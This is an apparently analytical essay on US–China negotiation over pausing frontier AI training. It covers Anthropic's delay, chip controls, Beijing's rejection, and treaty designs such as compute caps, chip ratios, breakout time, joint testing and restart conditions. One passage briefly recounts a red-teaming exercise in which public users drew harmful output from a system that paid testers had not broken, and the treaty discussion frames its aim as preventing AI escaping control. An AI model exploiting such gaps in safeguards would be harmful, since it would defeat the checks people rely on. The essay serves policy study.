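The law would bind American companies without a matching Chinese promise. This seems to conflict with Amodei's September position that American companies should not slow down alone while Chinese laboratories were free to advance. He answers that the Chinese laboratories would not be entirely free. According to thezvi, Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and he asks Congress to pass three bills on chip controls. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both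 infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first.

A delay that sets the leader back should be better evidence of sincerity than an essay. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" and said the American lead over Chinese models was rarely more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Six weeks is 12 to 23 percent of such a lead. But one company's delay doesn't reduce the national lead by that much, because its American competitors keep going. Google, for example, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18.

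The delay may not even have hurt Anthropic much. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that the company's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but if investors welcome a delay, an opportunistic company might announce one too. Chinese officials can at most learn something about Anthropic from the delay, and little about Washington, whose president had just promised not to let anyone stifle the technology.

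Some Americans distrusted the new proposal, as Beijing had distrusted the old one. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, accused Anthropic of trying to capture the regulators. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* reports his claim that the company was lobbying for rules to cover any model trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, about a hundredth of what frontier models use. Sacks argued that the full set of rules would apply even to a start-up that adapts an open-weight model of that size.

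If he is right about the number, the law could also shrink Chinese laboratories' foreign market, though it was presented as a limit on Anthropic and its American rivals. The largest known Chinese training runs used about twice that amount, so an American start-up could avoid the burden of the law by not building on the largest Chinese models.

OpenAI had matched Anthropic's commitment to let the evaluators in, but thezvi reports that the laboratories have not given them the full access an employee has, in order to protect their intellectual property. If companies restrict evaluators they chose and invited, they will probably show Chinese inspectors much less.

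### What caused the rejection

By early December, the measures that Amodei had linked together had made very different progress:

| Measure | Who gives something up | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies | American companies | Voluntary and incomplete |
| Legal speed limit on American companies | American companies | Proposal to Congress |
| Tighter controls on chips | Chinese laboratories and American chip sellers | New rule on November 16 |
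| Incident channel | Neither, apart from some information | Agreed in principle |
| Speed limit on both countries | Both | Amodei's suggestion only |

The American government had tightened the controls that hold China back but had set no legal limit on the pace of American laboratories. A Chinese official who had dismissed the slowdown in September as a cover for containment would feel vindicated. Ma had predicted that no company would slow down, but Anthropic did, and OpenAI had already paused some of its training in August.

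Chinese critics most often gave the controls as the reason for the rejection. Global Times called them containment, China Daily saw them as the latest in a series of restrictions, and Xiang thought they contradicted the request for cooperation. If the United States wants China to cooperate on frontier safety while restricting its access to compute, asked Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

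Three days after the new chip rules, Xi was still calling for coordination on AI safety, which suggests that the controls don't prevent cooperation that requires little sacrifice from China. They are a bigger obstacle to a limit on training, because Chinese laboratories would have to give up progress while Washington was already slowing them down.

The unequal effects of the slowdown are hard to separate from those of the controls that came with it. In the first two steps of Amodei's plan, only companies in democratic countries would slow down. On its own, this would have helped Chinese laboratories catch up, and Beijing could have welcomed it. The plan put China at a disadvantage because of the controls and the wider American lead that Amodei expected to negotiate from. Chinese critics were therefore objecting to a disadvantage that the slowdown itself did not create.

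Hostile wording probably affected the tone of Beijing's reply more than its substance. Amodei's talk of "grave danger" was easy for the foreign ministry to attack, and Anthropic had already urged Americans in a May policy paper "not to make it easier for the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] to catch up". But Qi's experts also read Johnson's and Bessent's refusal to slow down as an attempt to contain China. If they see containment in two opposite American policies, politer wording in one of them is unlikely to change their minds.

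It remains possible that Beijing would have refused any slowdown. China benefits from continuing, since its models are gaining users abroad and Xi wants to seize what he considers a historic opportunity. None of the officials and commentators who condemned the controls promised that China would slow down if Washington lifted them. The safety framework shows that Chinese regulators worry about losing control, but it only calls for vigilance and does not show a willingness to stop.

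The evidence does not show whether Beijing objects only to these terms or would object to any. Its answer to an offer that limited both countries and eased the chip controls in return could show which, but neither Amodei nor the American government has made such an offer.

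## Ways to even out the cost

Washington doubts that China would agree to stop. On September 8, Bessent said that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The Center for American Progress thinks Chinese cooperation might remove that objection. A fairer bargain could change how far the trailing power may advance, how much compute each country may use, what the trailing power receives for stopping, who declares that the trigger has been crossed, or how the halt ends.

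### A catch-up allowance that stops short of the threshold

A catch-up halt closes the gap by letting a second country build a dangerous system. A safer version would set a lower stopping point for the follower. The leader stops at the threshold, and the follower keeps training until it is, say, two months of progress short of that threshold. A follower that starts seven months behind then finishes two months behind, so the leader loses five months of its lead and the follower forgoes only the last two months of catching up.

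The allowance would also make a false alarm less useful. If an American government declared a crossing just to freeze China, it would preserve two months of its lead instead of seven.

However, the allowance works only if testers can tell where the follower stands. Epoch AI's index value for Qwen3-Max could be too low by almost seven months of progress. If the treaty's testers could be wrong by that much, the follower would have to stop about seven months early to be sure of staying below the threshold, which would leave no allowance. A test designed for automated research might be more precise. But Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it, so the follower might discover only afterwards that it had crossed the threshold. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier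 version of the draft treaty, Scher (2025) compares this kind of approach to driving towards a cliff edge in fog.

Even if the tests were accurate, the allowance would deliberately bring a second state close to the danger. If each doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months of progress, a follower two months below the threshold could cross it with about 50% more compute. One reply is that without an agreement, the follower would reach the same point anyway, with no inspectors and no duty to stop there. That is a good reason to prefer the allowance to a race, but not to a joint halt, if the follower would accept one.

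### Equal limits on compute

A treaty can avoid some of these measurement problems by limiting something that inspectors can count, as the draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute does in detail. The institute is an American research group that wants to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks, until people know how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but developers can't predict that, so the draft limits the number of calculations used in training. It would stop frontier training as soon as it took effect, without waiting for a trigger and before anyone had built an automated researcher.

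| Training run | Rule for both countries |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² calculations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve it |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ | Banned |

The same rules would cut American training runs more than Chinese ones. New American runs would shrink from around 10²⁷ calculations to a thousandth of that, and the largest Chinese runs to a twentieth of their present size. Even DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, would be too large. The United States would keep its better existing models but lose its means of extending its lead, and China would lose its means of catching up.

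The draft gives the follower equal formal power. A council that initially consists of the United States and China would govern the agreement by consensus, so either country could block the other's medium-sized training runs. This should make the agreement look less like an American instrument. It also weakens enforcement, because inspecting a suspected secret site requires the same consensus. Either country could refuse an inspection on its own soil, and the other would have to rely on its own intelligence services.

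To verify the limits, governments would register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s within 120 days, including its location and the chips' serial numbers. An appendix allows two years to find the smallest clusters. Inspectors would then have to distinguish training a model from running one, and Scher describes two methods for this. Chips in a large training run constantly exchange updates, so slow connections between groups of chips would make training inefficient but still let each group run existing models. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the work a data centre reports and check that the results match.

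The United States would have more data centres to open to inspection, but registering chips would be more awkward for China. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025. China would be more likely to register them honestly if Washington promised not to pursue the suppliers.

The draft also describes how the two countries might work up to these limits in stages. They would begin with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. The second stage would add secure communication channels, yearly confidential reports on the most consequential systems, and advance notice of large training runs. They would negotiate limits and test inspections only in the third stage. The incident channel that the two governments agreed on in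 September belongs to the second stage.

A staged start places little burden on the leader, because both powers can keep training at full speed through the first two stages. But the follower has to report the locations and capacities of its data centres before the United States limits its own training at all. If export controls widen the gap in the meantime, the follower will also negotiate the limits from a weaker position. In return, it would learn of large American training runs before the models came out.

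### A fixed ratio of chips

Equal limits on training runs would leave the leader with a larger stock of chips, ready for use when training resumed. A treaty could instead fix a ratio, such as four American chips for every Chinese one. To get there from 16 to one, the United States could switch off three-quarters of its chips, China could buy enough to quadruple its stock, or each could do part of this. If copying closes half the gap, the American lead after the restart would eventually settle at around three months instead of 6.5.

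A ratio would also stop the leader from increasing its advantage during the halt. The draft by Scher and colleagues would similarly let the council limit yearly chip production, to stop members from building up the capacity to resume training quickly. But both countries would have to consent to the limit, and the one adding chips faster could refuse.

A ratio has a political drawback because it makes one side's inferiority official. Japan's nationalists turned against the naval ratios that their government had accepted, and Beijing would have to defend a treaty that allowed it a quarter of America's chips. A ratio that fell from 16 to eight and then to four on agreed dates would be easier to defend as a route towards equality. But the leader would lose more of its advantage with each step, giving it a growing reason to leave before the next one.

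Negotiators could also write equal rules without mentioning the unequal stocks, as the draft does. This would spare the trailing power embarrassment but would not reduce its disadvantage.

### Equal breakout time

The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's uranium and centrifuges so that, if Iran abandoned the deal, it would have needed about a year to produce enough material for a bomb. This interval is called breakout time. An AI agreement could similarly limit how quickly a state could pass the threshold after leaving. Each state could choose its own combination of chips and models as long as it stayed at least a year from the threshold, so a state with weaker models could keep more chips.

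This is very hard on a leader with many chips, though it sounds fair to the follower. Figures from Scher and colleagues imply that 100,000 H100s would need about 117 days for a training run of 10²⁷ calculations. Suppose a run of this size would produce a system past the threshold, and the leader has 1.6 million H100s while the follower has 100,000. These stocks are invented, but they match the ratio of 16 to one. The last column assumes that a follower seven months behind needs about 4.5 times as much computation, at 3.25 months per doubling.

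| | Leader | Follower with equally good methods | Follower seven months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout time with all its chips | 7 days | 117 days | 17 months |
| Chips it could keep with a 12-month limit | 32,000 | 32,000 | All 100,000 |
| Share it would give up | 98% | 68% | None |

The leader could keep more chips if it deleted its strongest models and its researchers worked only with older ones. But nobody can delete a published model, so deletion can't reduce capability below that of the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese. A leader that went back to that level would have no lead left. Once the leader has built an automated researcher, its breakout time is zero unless it destroys that system. A limit on breakout time therefore has to begin well before the first crossing, as the halt in the draft does.

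Locks on the chips could lengthen breakout time at a lower cost. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let either country permanently shut down the other's clusters, and chips that stop working unless several states keep renewing their licences. They use an estimate of two to five years to develop chips that could withstand tampering by a skilled government.

Hidden chips are a further problem. In *Is a pause enforceable?*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for verifying or enforcing a halt, and estimate that detection of secret computing capacity breaks down at around 10,000 H100s even if the owner does not actively hide it. By the same arithmetic as before, 10,000 chips would take a little over a day to exceed the draft's limit of 10²⁴ calculations, but more than three years to complete a run of 10²⁷.

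That protection would weaken over time. Better methods have historically cut the computation needed for a given ability by about two-thirds each year. After two years of such progress, the three-year run would take about 130 days. The draft therefore also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence, though Scher considers the difficulty of verifying that ban one of its weak points. Given this uncertainty, a treaty that needs one year of breakout time in practice might have to aim for two or three.

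### Chips and other benefits in return for restraint

The leader could also offer the follower something in return for stopping. The draft offers AI chips, much as the nuclear powers offered civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up the bomb. Members would normally get approval to sell chips to each other, but not to countries outside the agreement. For China, this would reverse much of the American export control policy and answer the complaint that a joint halt stops laboratories already held back by those controls. American companies would earn money from the sales, and the leader would be at a disadvantage mainly at the restart, when it faced a better-equipped rival.

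The main objection to compensation is that China would keep the chips if the agreement collapsed. Scher and colleagues answer it partly by treating chips and chipmaking machines differently. AI chips typically last only a few years, but a machine can help a country produce them for much longer. Their proposal would therefore require both council members to consent to machine sales, so Washington could keep blocking them.

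A country that left the agreement would also have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its chip clusters and advanced chipmaking machines. Neither power seems likely to do so. As a last resort, the draft permits sabotage and military strikes to prevent superintelligence, but a threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centres isn't very credible. The United States, as the leader, could rent out chips instead of selling them and cut off access if China broke its promise, but China would then have to trust the United States with that control.

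Beijing may not value the chips as highly as Washington expects, since it has already told Chinese companies to hold off buying the H200. The draft would also restrict research on more efficient AI chips and better ways to make them, which would put China's own chip industry under pressure. The restriction would hold back the leading companies too, but China would be left relying on foreign chips and would not be free to learn how to make equally good ones. An exemption that let Chinese factories catch up with existing technology might be worth more to Beijing than the chips. The leader would also give up more by granting it, since China would keep the benefit after the agreement ended.

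The timing of compensation matters too. As in Stafford and Trager's model, a follower that stops first may find that the leader no longer needs to compensate it. If the leader instead delivers everything on the first day, the follower may no longer have a reason to stay stopped. Monthly deliveries tied to compliance would limit what either side could lose.

Sharing safety research would carry less risk for the leader. The Center for American Progress recommends that both countries publish their latest work on alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the goals people intend, and on keeping models under control. It argues that these methods give no lasting competitive advantage. The United States might benefit even if it published alone, because Chinese developers could build the methods into open-weight models used worldwide. But access to this research would hardly compensate China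 for months of lost progress. Methods that make a model more reliable can also make it more useful, so sharing them could still help a rival.

### Testers who answer to more than one government

A shared test might ease the fear that the leader will falsely announce that the threshold has been crossed, which compensation does not address. The Center for American Progress notes a proposal from Beijing for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm, and suggests that a working group explore what it means. The proposal gives negotiators a starting point.

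Under a joint declaration, both countries' testers would have to agree that a system had crossed the threshold. Another option is to add testers from a neutral body and let any two of the three decide. Suppose, for illustration, that each team recognises a real crossing 80 percent of the time, raises a false alarm 10 percent of the time, and makes its mistakes independently of the others:

| Who declares | Real crossings declared | False alarms | Real crossings declared if the leader's team always says no | False alarms if the leader's team always says yes |
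|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader's team alone | 80% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| Both countries' teams | 64% | 1% | 0% | 10% |
| Any two of three teams | 90% | 3% | 64% | 19% |

Requiring both countries to agree gives the follower the best protection against a sham, but it doesn't stop the leader from hiding a real crossing, because the leader's team can always say no. Requiring two of three teams to agree is a better compromise if the neutral team is in fact neutral. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested both American and Chinese models, but Beijing would probably not accept a close American ally as the neutral team. The real figures would also be worse than these, since teams that used the same flawed test would tend to make the same mistake.

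A shared trigger would expose the leader's unreleased models to outsiders. The draft by Scher and colleagues would reduce this exposure by having an international technical body run the tests in monitored facilities. Governments could receive a summary of the results but could not access another country's model without its owner's consent. The follower would have to accept the same terms once its models came close to the threshold. American companies already restrict the evaluators they invite, so the body would need a legal right of entry.

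Joint testers could also argue for months while training continued. Under another rule in the draft, the head of the technical body may tighten the compute limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. A trigger could avoid long delays in the same way, with a neutral official ordering a stop that lapses after 30 days unless both governments confirm it. Each side would lose at most a month to a false alarm, though either government could still end a justified halt after 30 days by refusing to confirm it.

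### A fixed term and agreed conditions for restarting

The follower is more likely to accept a halt if it knows the leader can't extend the halt at will. Finke distinguishes between conditions for relaxing an agreement, for example by raising its compute limit one step, and conditions for ending it. Finke grades each condition by how accurately it tracks the danger, how much freedom it leaves governments, how easily they can verify it, and whether earlier treaties have used it successfully. Finke considers accuracy the most important and precedent the least. The last column below adds a judgement about who would benefit.

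| Condition for relaxing the halt | Accuracy (Finke) | Ease of verification (Finke) | Whom it probably favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | The state with more chips at the restart |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | The state that can resume fastest |
| No AI incidents | Medium | High | A state that wants the halt to last |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | The state with the best models to study |
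| A joint international AI project | Medium | High | The follower, if it gains access to the leader's work |

States could manipulate several of these conditions. A state that wanted the halt to continue could cause an AI incident on purpose, while one that wanted to restart could choose an easy safety test. Finke describes an experiment in which hired testers spent 3,000 hours attacking an AI system, and none of them got harmful output in every one of the ten test cases. When the challenge opened to the public, several people did so within five days.

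The two countries could reduce the leader's advantage in safety research by testing methods on open-weight models that both can examine. A method that works on these models might still fail on an automated researcher, so the joint testers would need to run the final tests.

Finke would set up an organisation at the start of the halt to propose conditions covering AI escaping control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society, and the members would have to accept them. If they still disagreed after the five-year term, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end.

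If the halt ended unless everyone agreed to extend it, a country that wanted to restart could refuse an extension. This default would suit the United States better than China if export controls stayed in place, because the American advantage in chips would have grown by the time the halt ended. A chip ratio, or a Chinese chip industry that caught up, would weaken that advantage. If the halt instead lasted until everyone agreed to end it, either power could hold the other back indefinitely.

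The four-month notice period also favours the leader, though Finke designed it to let members respond to a newcomer outside the agreement. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in one comparison.

Four months' notice from either country would give the United States more warning than China. If China left and then advanced at normal speed, it would need another seven months after the notice period to match the leader's current models, so the United States would have 11 months to respond. If the United States left, it would start pulling further ahead after four months. China could use those months to prepare, but not to train a better model. A fairer clause would require longer notice from the leader, perhaps 11 months, compared with four from the follower.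 An honest leader would lose little by accepting this, although its reputation might be the only thing holding it to the promise.

Both countries would also need to restart on the same date, because separate terms could nearly double the lead.

### The remedies compared

In this table, E marks entries based on a measurement or an actual case, and R marks entries based on reasoning. Most entries are R because no government has tried these remedies on AI.

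| Remedy | Leader's cost | Follower's cost | Effect on suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch-up allowance that stops two months short | Five months of a seven-month lead (R) | The last two months of catching up (R) | Lower in Beijing, higher in Washington (R) |
| Equal limit on training runs | New runs shrink to about a thousandth of current size (E) | New runs shrink to about a twentieth (E) | Lower, since both have the same limits and vetoes (R) |
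| Chip ratio of four to one | About half of its eventual lead (R) | Official second place (R) | Lower at first, but a ratio can become a grievance, as Japan's did (E) |
| Equal breakout time | Nearly all its chips, or its best models (R) | Little while it is behind (R) | Lower in Beijing, much higher in Washington (R) |
| Chips in return for restraint | A better-equipped rival at the restart (R) | Dependence on foreign chips (R) | Uncertain, since Beijing discouraged purchases of the H200 (E) |
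| Shared safety research | Small (R) | Small (R) | Slightly lower (R) |
| Joint or third-party testing | Outsiders examine its unreleased models (R) | The same, once it nears the threshold (R) | Probably lower, since China has itself proposed joint testing (E) |
| Fixed term with agreed conditions | Less control over the restart (R) | May restart with an even larger shortage of chips (R) | Lower if both restart on the same date (R) |
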